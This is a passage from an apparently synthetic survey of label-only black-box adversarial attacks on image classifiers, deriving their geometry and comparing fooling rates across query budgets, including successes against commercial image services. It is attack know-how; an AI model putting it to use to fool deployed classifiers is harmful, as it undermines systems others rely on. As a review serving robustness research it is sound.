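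On 100 ImageNet photographs, an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 reached a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The targeted attack reached 71.99, 38.79 and 10.95 at the same query counts. After five rounds, a typical targeted attack was therefore still far outside any commonly used bound.

The probes, each of length *D*/*d*, depend on the 26 halvings. A random direction in *d* dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary, so a typical probe moves only *D*/*d* × 1/√*d*, or *D* × *d*^(−3/2), towards or away from it. The binary search has exactly this precision. If it stopped much earlier, almost all probes would land on the same side of the boundary and get the same label.

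Longer probes would need fewer halvings. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the probes several orders of magnitude longer on two sets of small images, the attack did about as well as before. With probes of length *D*/100, each search on ImageNet would take 16 halvings instead of 26, which would save about 60 queries out of 1,000.

The default length also requires a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values. At *D* = 9.75, a probe changes each coordinate by about 0.0000002, but adjacent levels in an ordinary image file are 0.004 apart, so rounding would make all the probes nearly identical.

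### How much 100 labels reveal about the boundary

One can calculate how good the estimate in step 3 is. Suppose the boundary is flat near the current image, and the image lies exactly on it. Let *n* be the true normal, with length 1, and let *u*₁, …, *u*_B be the random directions of the *B* probes, also with length 1. The label of probe *i* reveals only the sign of *u*ᵢ · *n*, which says which side of the boundary the probe is on. The estimate is

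$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \operatorname{sign}(u_i \cdot n)\, u_i .$$

The signs flip every direction that points the wrong way, so each probe adds |*u*ᵢ · *n*| to the part of *v* that lies along *n*. For a random direction in *d* dimensions, |*u*ᵢ · *n*| averages about √(2/(π*d*)), so after *B* probes the part of *v* along *n* is about *B*√(2/(π*d*)).

The rest of *v* is error. In many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the squares of their lengths add up, and *v* has a length of about √*B*. Dividing gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal:

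$$\cos(v, n) \approx \frac{B\sqrt{2/\pi d}}{\sqrt{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} .$$

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate, and a cosine of 0 would be useless. The approximation holds when *B* is much smaller than *d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a version that also works for larger *B*, which for a classifier without random answers becomes

$$\cos(v, n) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi (d-1)/2B}} .$$

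| Dimensions searched | Cosine from 100 probes | Probes needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 0.02 | about 79,000 |
| 9,408 | 0.08 | about 4,900 |
| 972 | 0.25 | about 510 |

For a full ImageNet image, 100 labels give an estimate of the normal that is almost 89 degrees off. Its cosine with the true normal is still ten times the typical value of 0.002 for one random direction, which is enough for HopSkipJump to make progress. But the cosine grows only with the square root of the number of probes, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. This is the main reason small budgets are hard for attacks that estimate the normal.

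### Searching fewer dimensions

The formula suggests a remedy, which is to search fewer dimensions. The attacker chooses a subspace, meaning all the changes one can build by combining a limited set of patterns, and draws the probes only from it. If the subspace has *m* dimensions, the probes estimate the part of the normal that lies inside it. Let ρ be the length of that part, between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues prove a result that, for short probes and many dimensions, amounts to

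$$\cos(v, n) \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi m}} .$$

This beats a search of the full space only if ρ is greater than √(*m*/*d*). For 972 dimensions out of 150,528, the threshold is 0.08. A randomly chosen subspace has a ρ of almost exactly √(*m*/*d*) and so gains nothing, which is why the patterns have to suit the classifier.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so much of the normal to the decision boundary often lies in changes that vary slowly across the image. Li and colleagues tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total. One consisted of small images enlarged by interpolation, and another of low-frequency waves. For the third, they computed gradients for 280,000 images on five other networks and extracted the most common patterns.

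They measured a ρ of about 0.5, which by the formula doubles the cosine from 0.02 to 0.04. They report about 0.06, which is more than their own theorem allows for these values. Doubling the cosine would otherwise take four times as many probes.

Li and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They set bounds on the mean squared change, which are converted here to ℓ2 sizes. The subspace column shows the results for low-frequency waves.

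| Queries | ℓ2 bound | HopSkipJump, full space | HopSkipJump, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 2% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28% | 66% |

With only 50 pairs the rates are imprecise, but the trend is consistent. At the looser bound the subspace helped most at 5,000 and 10,000 queries, and at the tighter bound the benefit came after more queries. The patterns computed from the other networks took more work to produce but did no better than the two simple kinds.

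Restricting an attack to a subspace can also make success impossible. If the nearest point of a flat boundary is at distance *r*, an attack that changes the image only within the subspace needs a change of at least *r*/ρ to cross the boundary. With *r* = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the nearest misclassified image in the subspace is 6 away, so the attack fails at ε = 5 however many queries it has. Attacks confined to a subspace are therefore fast at loose bounds, but at tight ones their fooling rate may reach a limit that more queries can't raise. This limit is lower for classifiers that depend on fine detail, because they have a small ρ for smooth patterns.

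### Bayes Attack

Each query in Bayes Attack is a complete guess at a successful change within the bound. The attack does not estimate the normal, and it needs no misclassified starting image or binary search. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding the maximum of an unknown function using few evaluations. Here that function is the two-valued objective, which is −1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

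Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many inputs, so Shukla and colleagues search over a small grid of between 5 × 5 and 18 × 18 values per colour, or at most 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 values in total. Under an ℓ2 bound, these values set the strengths of low-frequency waves, which a Fourier transform turns into a full-sized change to the image. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attack enlarges each value into a block of uniform colour. The Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 size and the enlargement preserves ℓ∞ size, so a grid that meets the bound gives a full-sized change that meets it too.

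The attack starts with five random guesses, which count towards the budget. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all guesses so far. This is a statistical model that gives, for any untried guess, a predicted value and an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near earlier guesses and grows with distance from them.
2. Choose the guess with the highest expected improvement, E[max(*h*(δ) − *h*\*, 0)], where *h*(δ) is the model's uncertain prediction for the change δ and *h*\* is the best value so far.
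3. Shrink the guess if it exceeds the bound (for ℓ2, by scaling it down; for ℓ∞, by clipping each value to between −ε and ε).
4. Enlarge it to a full-sized change, add it to the photograph and query the classifier.
5. Stop if the label is wrong or the budget has run out. Otherwise add the failure to the data and repeat.

In one example from Shukla and colleagues, a change built from 972 values made ResNet-50 label a studio couch as a shoe store.

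Shukla and colleagues compared Bayes Attack with several other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 queries per photograph. OPT looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and Sign-OPT is a version of it that replaces binary searches with comparisons that need fewer queries. They added Sign-OPT-FFT, which confines Sign-OPT to low-frequency waves, to find out how much of the benefit comes from the subspace. These are the fooling rates in per cent for untargeted ℓ2 attacks.

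| Network | ε | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | OPT | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT-FFT | Bayes Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 8.52 | 6.99 | 7.64 | 13.74 | 13.99 | 20.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 15.39 | 14.76 | 15.84 | 24.68 | 29.26 | 37.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 26.97 | 28.37 | 32.53 | 43.51 | 55.97 | 66.67 |
| Inception-v3 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.63 | 3.00 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 11.39 |
| Inception-v3 | 10 | 6.88 | 5.51 | 6.88 | 14.26 | 15.39 | 22.65 |
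| Inception-v3 | 20 | 14.52 | 12.89 | 16.27 | 22.78 | 34.79 | 39.92 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 11.23 | 10.30 | 11.09 | 19.81 | 21.40 | 24.04 |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 21.27 | 21.53 | 21.79 | 35.80 | 42.93 | 43.46 |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 39.37 | 40.82 | 43.86 | 60.63 | 70.81 | 71.99 |

Bayes Attack has the highest fooling rate in every row, though on VGG-16 it leads by only about one point or less at ε = 10 and ε = 20. Part of the benefit comes from the subspace. On ResNet-50, using low-frequency waves raised Sign-OPT's rate by about 12 points at ε = 20 but by only a quarter of a point at ε = 5, as one would expect if the subspace often has no misclassified image that close to the original.

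The HopSkipJump column is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' own results. They report a median distance of 9.75 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, so about half their attacks would succeed at ε = 10, whereas Shukla and colleagues measured 14.76%. Chen and colleagues used only 100 images from ten classes, but the resulting margin of error of about 10 points cannot explain a 35-point gap. The two groups may have used different starting images or settings, and with only five rounds in the budget, small differences in either could matter a lot. If Chen and colleagues' figure is right, HopSkipJump was stronger than Bayes Attack at this bound.

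The reported differences are larger under ℓ∞ bounds. Shukla and colleagues also tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, but they give no ℓ2 results for these two. The cap is again 1,000 queries, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Target | Goal | ε | OPT | Sign-OPT | Bayes Attack | Bayes Attack's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 5.73% | 10.31% | 67.48% | 46 |
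| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 2.87% | 7.51% | 44.29% | 72 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 7.53% | 15.85% | 78.47% | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 12.55% | 31.87% | 70.38% | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 0.1 | 0% | 3.50% | 48.93% | 149 |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 0.3 | 2.91% | 7.02% | 90.35% | 28 |
| MNIST | Targeted | 0.3 | 0% | 2.41% | 26.23% | 130 |

This comparison leaves out the strongest rivals, RayS and the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump, although Shukla and colleagues describe RayS as an attack made for ℓ∞. For HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, which implies a fooling rate a little under 50% at ε = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, they found that about 70% of its untargeted attacks stayed within 8/255 (0.031) after 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump thus matched Bayes Attack's rate under a tighter bound, though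 on different networks. The tables show that Bayes Attack works well with few queries, but they exaggerate its lead over the attacks available at the time.

### What a Gaussian process learns from identical failures

Bayesian optimisation normally learns from how good each guess was. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that did this with confidence scores. It scored each guess by the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. A failed guess at −0.2 was therefore much closer to success than one at −4, so the optimiser's model could learn which changes were promising.

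With labels only, every failure returns −1, and the first 0 ends the attack. The model therefore never sees two different values. Shukla and colleagues reply that it still keeps track of uncertainty, which steers the search away from guesses close to earlier ones. The formula for expected improvement bears them out, and also shows how little this is. The best value so far is always −1. If the model predicts −1 everywhere, as the data suggest, the expected improvement at δ is

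$$\mathbb{E}[\max(h(\delta)+1,\,0)] = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma(\delta),$$

where σ(δ) is the model's uncertainty. The best next guess is then simply the most uncertain one, which is the one farthest from all earlier failures. The attack spreads its guesses out, but does not work out where the boundary is.

Spreading out the guesses helps somewhat. After a failed change δ, the farthest guess within the bound is −δ, and if δ moved the image away from a flat boundary, −δ moves it closer. But in 972 dimensions even random guesses are far apart, because the cosine between two random directions is typically only 0.03. Much of the attack's strength may come from making large, smooth changes that use most of the distance the bound allows.

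Two other results suggest that using low-frequency waves matters more than how the attack chooses its next guess. Shukla and colleagues found that several alternatives to expected improvement worked equally well, which would be surprising if the choice of guess mattered much. When they replaced the low-frequency waves with random patterns, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 at ε = 20 fell from 66.67% to 33.33%. They did not report a test of random guessing among low-frequency waves. If its fooling rate came close to 66.67%, the Gaussian process would be adding little.

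The query counts also suggest that success depends mostly on the image, with the attack succeeding on some images within a few queries and failing on others even after using the whole budget. If every query had the same chance of success on every image, a fooling rate of 67.48% after 1,000 queries would imply an average of about 410 queries per success. The actual average on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ bound was 46.

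### Why rankings change with the budget

The success rate of this kind of attack rises steeply with the first queries and then flattens. An attack that estimates the normal improves slowly at first but keeps improving, so it may overtake the first kind as the number of queries grows.

Shukla and colleagues plotted these curves for the ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, and Bayes Attack led at every budget up to 1,000. Judging from their average query counts, the lead may not have lasted much longer on VGG-16 at ε = 20. Bayes Attack's successes averaged 49 queries, so at least nine-tenths of them came within 490 queries, and the second half of the budget added at most about 7 points to its fooling rate. Sign-OPT-FFT's successes averaged 908 queries, so at least half came after query 815. Its rate rose from at most about 35% at that point to 70.81% at query 1,000, only 1.2 points behind Bayes Attack.

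Shukla and colleagues also ran the competing attacks with more queries under ℓ∞ bounds. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed about five times as many queries to reach the 70% fooling rate that Bayes Attack had reached with a budget of 1,000. On MNIST, neither OPT nor Sign-OPT matched Bayes Attack's fooling rate even with 50,000 queries. They did not run Bayes Attack beyond 1,000 queries, so the plots do not show whether it would have stayed ahead with a larger budget.

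Chen and colleagues measured a reversal between OPT and the Boundary Attack in the median distance of untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

With 5,000 queries and a bound of 20, OPT succeeds on more than half the images and the Boundary Attack on fewer than half. With 20,000 queries and a bound of 4, it is the other way round.

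## Fooling rate under an ℓ2 bound

Most label-only attacks minimise ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary usually changes smoothly with the search direction, which gives the attacker a slope to follow that the label alone does not.

Let *g*(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction θ. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at distance *r*, and θ is at an angle φ to the line towards that point, then

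$$g(\theta) = \frac{r}{\cos\varphi} .$$

With *r* = 3, a direction 85° off meets the boundary at a distance of 34.4. Turning 5° closer roughly halves that to 17.3, and at 70° it is 8.8. An attacker can therefore reduce the distance by making many small turns and keeping the ones that help. ℓ2 also measures length the same way in every direction, so ordinary plane geometry holds in any plane through the original image.

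A real boundary is only roughly flat, and *g* can jump where a direction meets a separate region of misclassified images. An attack that keeps reducing the distance can also get stuck. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) reports this for QEBA, the subspace attack of Li and colleagues. QEBA's images often kept the label of the random starting point and sometimes ended up far from the best solution.

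### Which ℓ2 bounds papers use

An evaluator needs a bound ε to compute a fooling rate from the final distances, but papers choose very different values and state them in different units. Maho and colleagues give ℓ2 norms, and *Triangle Attack* gives root-mean-square changes per coordinate. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses √(0.001 × *d*), where *d* is the number of coordinates.

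| Source | Bound as stated | ℓ2 size at 224 × 224 | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | ℓ2 size | 5, 10, 20 | 0.013, 0.026, 0.052 |
| Maho and colleagues | ℓ2 size | 5, 10, 30 | 0.013, 0.026, 0.077 |
| *Triangle Attack* | Root-mean-square change | 3.9, 19.4, 38.8 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Mean squared change | 3.9, 12.3 | 0.01, 0.032 |
| Xu and colleagues | √(0.001 × *d*) | 12.3 | 0.032 |

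The loosest ℓ2 bound is ten times the tightest, and the choice of bound can affect the fooling rate more than the choice of attack. After 1,000 queries per image, SurFree's fooling rate on the network ResNet-18 was 31% at ε = 5 and 96% at ε = 30.

A fixed ℓ2 bound is also stricter for larger images. This may partly explain the low fooling rates that Shukla and colleagues found on Inception-v3, which normally takes 299 × 299 pixel images. Bounding the root-mean-square change instead avoids this problem.

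CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 coordinates, so Xu and colleagues' rule gives a bound of 1.75. This bound is loose for an ordinary classifier. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) reports average distances of about 0.7 for three label-only attacks after 1,000 queries, so well over half of the images must lie within 1.75.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2017) starts at a misclassified image and repeats two moves. It first takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again, keeping the new image only if the label remains wrong.

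The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long to treat the boundary as flat, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often.

Each query thus tests one random move, and a failed move affects nothing except the step length. A calculation shows why this makes slow progress. Suppose the boundary is flat, the current image lies on it at distance *D* = 30, and the nearest boundary point is at *r* = 3. The cosine *c* between the current direction and the normal is then 0.1. If the attacker explored *k* new directions perfectly, all at right angles to one another, the distance would fall to about

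$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{c^2 + k/d}} .$$

For *k* = 1,000 and *d* = 150,528, the distance is 23.3. Even a thousand perfectly explored directions would cut the distance by only 22%, and the Boundary Attack explores each direction with just one or two queries and short steps. Searching a good subspace helps a lot. QEBA's subspaces have 9,408 dimensions and contain about half the length of the normal, so *k*/*d* becomes 0.25 × 1,000 / 9,408, and the distance falls to 15.7.

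In Rossi's test of ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack's average distance was still 34.22 after 1,000 queries, close to the median that Chen and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

### Searching over directions

OPT, from 2018, minimises *g*(θ) directly. It measures the distance to the boundary in the current direction and in slightly turned ones, and uses the differences to estimate which way to turn. Each measurement takes several queries because finding *g*(θ) requires a binary search. According to Rossi, a good approximation takes four to eight queries, so 1,000 queries allow at most 250 measurements. OPT may need more precise measurements than these, since it compares distances that differ very little.

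Sign-OPT, which appeared a year later, replaces most of these measurements with a single query each. It queries the point at the current distance *g*(θ) along the turned direction. The label there is wrong only if the turned direction reaches the boundary sooner than the current one, so the attacker learns which direction is better but not by how much. Sign-OPT then adds up the random turns, each with a plus or minus sign, much as HopSkipJump does with its probes, and its estimate improves just as slowly.

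Sign-OPT fooled the classifier more often than OPT with the same query budget, even though its one-query comparison gives less information. *Triangle Attack* tested both against ResNet-18 on 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 queries per photograph. At ε = 19.4, OPT fooled the model on 36.0% of images and Sign-OPT on 49.5%. At ε = 3.9, the rates were 6.0% and 13.0%.

### Geometric shortcuts

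Other attacks use the flatness of the boundary to save queries. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced qFool, which adds random noise to the photograph until the label changes, uses a binary search to find a nearby boundary point, and estimates the normal there from random probes. If the boundary is flat, the normal is nearly the same at the boundary point closest to the photograph, so qFool searches outward from the original photograph along the estimated normal. It then repeats the estimate and the search from the new boundary point.

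qFool uses most of its queries to estimate the normal, although papers often group it with attacks that avoid doing so. Its use of geometry reduces the number of rounds, with at most four needed for 10,000 queries. On 50 photographs and ResNet-50, the median change after about 10,000 queries corresponds to an ℓ2 size of 13.2 for the Boundary Attack, 3.9 for qFool and 2.5 for qFool with low-frequency probes. Liu and colleagues give no fooling rate for small budgets, and it cannot be estimated from the two successes they chose to show against Google's commercial image service. One took 500 queries and the other 1,500, with root-mean-square changes of about 0.002 and 0.009 respectively.

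SurFree spends no queries on the normal. It works in one flat slice at a time, which contains the original image, the current misclassified image and a random new direction. In this slice it considers the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current image. A point on the circle at angle θ, seen from the original, lies at distance *D* cos θ, so every other point on the circle is closer than the current image. If the boundary is a straight line in this slice, the circle also passes through the line's closest point to the original. The search on one slice goes like this:

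1. Draw a random direction, mostly from low frequencies, and make it perpendicular to the current direction and to up to 100 earlier ones.
2. Query the points at +30°, −30°, +20°, −20°, +10° and −10°, stopping at the first wrong label.
3. If all six keep the correct label, drop this direction, reduce the angles by 2% and start again.
4. Otherwise use a binary search of at most ten queries to find the largest angle that still gives a wrong label.

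Success at 30° cuts the distance by 13.4%, while success at 10° cuts it by 1.5%. A useless direction uses six queries and a useful one at most 16, so 1,000 queries cover at least 62 directions. The distance starts to fall immediately, whereas an attack that estimates the normal makes no progress until it has finished a batch of probes.

Maho and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with 350 correctly classified photographs, giving every attack the same starting image. GeoDA, another attack in their test, treats the decision boundary as flat and estimates its normal from low-frequency probes.

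| ℓ2 bound | Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 10 | 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 5 | 500 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |

SurFree's advantage is clearest at 500 queries. By 1,000 queries at ε = 5, it leads QEBA by one point, far less than the sampling error for 350 images. QEBA reached a smaller average distance from about 3,750 queries on, and at 10,000 queries the averages were 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree. (The paper gives the network's accuracy as 0.3024. This is almost certainly its error rate, since the standard ResNet-18 in PyTorch is about 70% accurate, and anyone converting these rates to robust accuracy should use the higher figure.)

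Much of SurFree's performance depends on how it chooses random directions. When it drew them from all pixel changes, its average distance after 1,000 queries was 17.20. Drawing them from frequency patterns within 8 × 8-pixel blocks, as in JPEG compression, reduced this to 10.69, and matching their strengths to the photograph's own patterns reduced it to 10.22. Restricting the directions to low frequencies does not always help, however. Using only the lowest quarter of the frequencies computed over the whole image gave an average of 21.23, which is worse than using all pixel changes.

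Triangle Attack also works in slices, and it gives up on a useless one sooner. The original image, the current misclassified image and the next candidate form a triangle. Let β be its angle at the original and α its angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance is

$$D_{\text{new}} = D\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha} .$$

The attack starts with α = 90°, which makes the candidate's distance *D* cos β, so its first candidates lie on SurFree's circle. It then raises α after a success and lowers it by a twentieth as much after a failure, keeping it within about 6° of 90°. A larger α puts the candidate closer to the original image but makes it more likely to fail. At β = 11.25°, the smallest value the attack tries, the distance falls by 1.9% when α = 90° and by 3.9% when α is at its upper limit.

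If the classifier labels the candidates at +β and −β correctly, the attack moves to another slice, so a failed slice uses two queries instead of six. After a success, the attack searches for a larger β for only two rounds. It never moves the image all the way to the boundary, and adding binary searches to do so lowered the fooling rate.

Triangle Attack's geometric method fools few images by itself. On ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries and ε = 19.4, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of images when it built its triangles from raw pixel values, about half of OPT's rate. Building them from all frequencies raised the rate to 85.0%, and using only the lowest tenth raised it to 94.0%. Together with the results for Bayes Attack and SurFree, this is strong evidence that smooth changes, more than any particular search rule, make ℓ2 attacks work on small budgets.

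### Seven attacks on the same test

*Triangle Attack* allows a direct comparison at 1,000 queries. All attacks built their starting images the same way, and the experiments tested each network on 200 photographs that it classified correctly. The columns give fooling rates in per cent for root-mean-square changes of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 0.1 | ResNet-18, 0.05 | ResNet-18, 0.01 | Inception-v3, 0.1 | Inception-v3, 0.05 | Inception-v3, 0.01 |
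|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 67.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| Sign-OPT | 84.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 8.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.0 | 51.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Bayes Attack | 94.5 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 75.5 | 43.0 | 10.0 |
| GeoDA | 99.5 | 90.0 | 30.5 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 23.5 |
| SurFree | 98.5 | 87.0 | 36.0 | 87.5 | 67.5 | 24.5 |
| Triangle Attack | 100.0 | 94.0 | 51.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 30.0 |

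On ResNet-18, the best three attacks have nearly the same fooling rates at the loosest bound. At the tightest bound, Triangle Attack leads SurFree by 15.5 percentage points, which is more than chance would explain even if the two rates came from separate samples of 200 images. The lead was smaller on VGG-16, at 5 points with 200 images and 3.2 points in the supplement's test with 1,000.

*Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) repeats the claim that Triangle Attack beat its predecessors within 1,000 queries, but cites the original paper for it. Duwe and colleagues provide better support because they are a separate group and found that Triangle Attack did better than their own method at small query budgets.

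Triangle Attack's advantage disappears at tight bounds when more queries are allowed. On ResNet-18, it could not reach a fooling rate of 60% at a root-mean-square change of 0.01, even with 10,000 queries. A hybrid that switched to QEBA's estimates of the normal after 2,000 queries reached 95% by 7,000 queries, while the best existing attack needed 9,000 to reach 92%.

Triangle Attack's designers also tested it, GeoDA and SurFree on Tencent's commercial image service, using 20 photographs. With 200 queries and a root-mean-square change of 0.05, Triangle Attack succeeded on 15, GeoDA on 13 and SurFree on 12. A few hundred queries can therefore be enough to fool a deployed classifier, but 20 photographs are too few to rank the three attacks.

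Rates from the other papers do not belong in this table because the bounds or networks differ, but some can serve as a check. On VGG-16, Shukla and colleagues used ε = 20, almost the same as the 19.4 here. *Triangle Attack* reports 38.5% for OPT, 57.5% for Sign-OPT and 72.5% for Bayes Attack, all within about five points of the earlier rates. Its rate for HopSkipJump, 58.5%, is almost 18 points higher than the earlier one. Chen and colleagues' own results for HopSkipJump were also much better than those of Shukla and colleagues.

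### DeltaBound at 1,000 queries

Rossi designed DeltaBound for budgets of about 1,000 queries. Like OPT and Sign-OPT, it searches over directions, but it acts on each answer immediately. It makes a small random change to the current direction and queries the new one at a distance slightly shorter than the best so far, by about 2.5% at first and well under 1% later. If the label is correct, the attack has used only one query and tries another direction. If the label is wrong, the new direction is better by at least the required margin, and a short binary search then measures its distance.

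Requiring a minimum improvement avoids binary searches that would gain little, but if the minimum is too high, the attack rejects almost every candidate.

The comparison uses ℓ2 distances after 1,000 queries, averaged over 150 MNIST digits and 100 images for each other target. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier was trained in a way that made it harder to attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
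|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBound | 1.19 | 0.72 | 2.84 | 8.15 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.30 | 0.72 | 3.77 | 10.70 |
| SurFree | 1.63 | 0.68 | 3.71 | 6.73 |
| Boundary Attack | 4.95 | 4.55 | 8.97 | 34.22 |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

DeltaBound does best on MNIST and on the robust classifier. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it ties with HopSkipJump and loses narrowly to SurFree, even though Rossi chose DeltaBound's settings on that classifier. It loses to SurFree by a wider margin on ImageNet. Rossi did not test Triangle Attack, the strongest rival at this budget. The white-box row shows how far all of these attacks are from the smallest possible change. On ImageNet, SurFree's average change is 15 times as large as the white-box attack's.

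These averages give only a lower bound on the fooling rate. With an average of 8.15, at most 41% of the images can be at distance 20 or more, so DeltaBound's fooling rate at ε = 20 is at least 59%.

### ARS-OPT and its 13 rivals

The newest attack in this family is ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025. It keeps Sign-OPT's one-query comparisons and adds momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation by carrying part of the earlier movement into each new step. The attack stores the current direction θ and a second direction *m*, which accumulates past updates.

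1. Mix the two into a lookahead direction, (1 − *a*)θ + *am*, where *a* is between 0 and 1.
2. At the lookahead direction, compare *q* random turns with one query each, and combine the answers into a single estimated turn.
3. Measure how fast the distance changes along that turn, which requires finding the boundary again.
4. Update θ with this slope, and update *m* with a magnified version of it.

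The magnification corrects a bias. The estimated turn captures on average only a fraction (2(*q* − 1)/π + 1)/*d* of the true slope, so the attack divides by this fraction. With 200 comparisons and 150,528 coordinates, this multiplies the estimated slope by almost 1,200. The correction makes the estimate right on average but also magnifies its noise, and the errors in *m* presumably take many rounds to cancel.

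Xu and colleagues prove that the excess distance remaining after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*², compared with (ln *T*)/*T* for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the attack and assumes that the distance is a smooth, convex (roughly bowl-shaped) function of direction. The rate applies to long runs and does not imply an advantage in the first few rounds.

ARS-OPT and its variants were compared with 13 other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The targets were Inception-v4 (299 × 299 images) and Swin Transformer (224 × 224 images), and the smallest budget was 2,000 queries. ARS-OPT-S restricts the random turns to a subspace, and CGBA-H searches along semicircles. The figures below are average ℓ2 distances for some of the untargeted attacks that do not use a surrogate model.

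| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 4,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 4,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 26.41 | 9.90 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 14.33 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 28.03 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 26.35 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 23.58 | 13.06 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 20.04 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 8.08 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 16.99 | 7.02 |
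| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 7.83 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 17.01 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 10.61 | 3.99 |

At 2,000 queries, plain ARS-OPT is behind GeoDA and SurFree on both networks. By a budget of 4,000 queries it has overtaken them on Swin, but on Inception-v4 Sign-OPT is ahead of it from that budget onward, so momentum did not help there. At every budget, the subspace version is the best of these attacks on Swin but loses to QEBA on Inception-v4. The claim to surpass all 13 rivals therefore depends partly on the versions with surrogate models, which had the smallest distances in the untargeted tests on both networks.

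One test compared Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, with the root-mean-square change to each image limited to 0.032. After 2,000 queries, Sign-OPT fooled the model on 15.2% of images and ARS-OPT on 16.2%, a difference well within sampling error. The rates were 16.3% and 20.2% after 4,000 queries, and 19.4% and 30.7% after 10,000. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and Sign-OPT's by 4.2.

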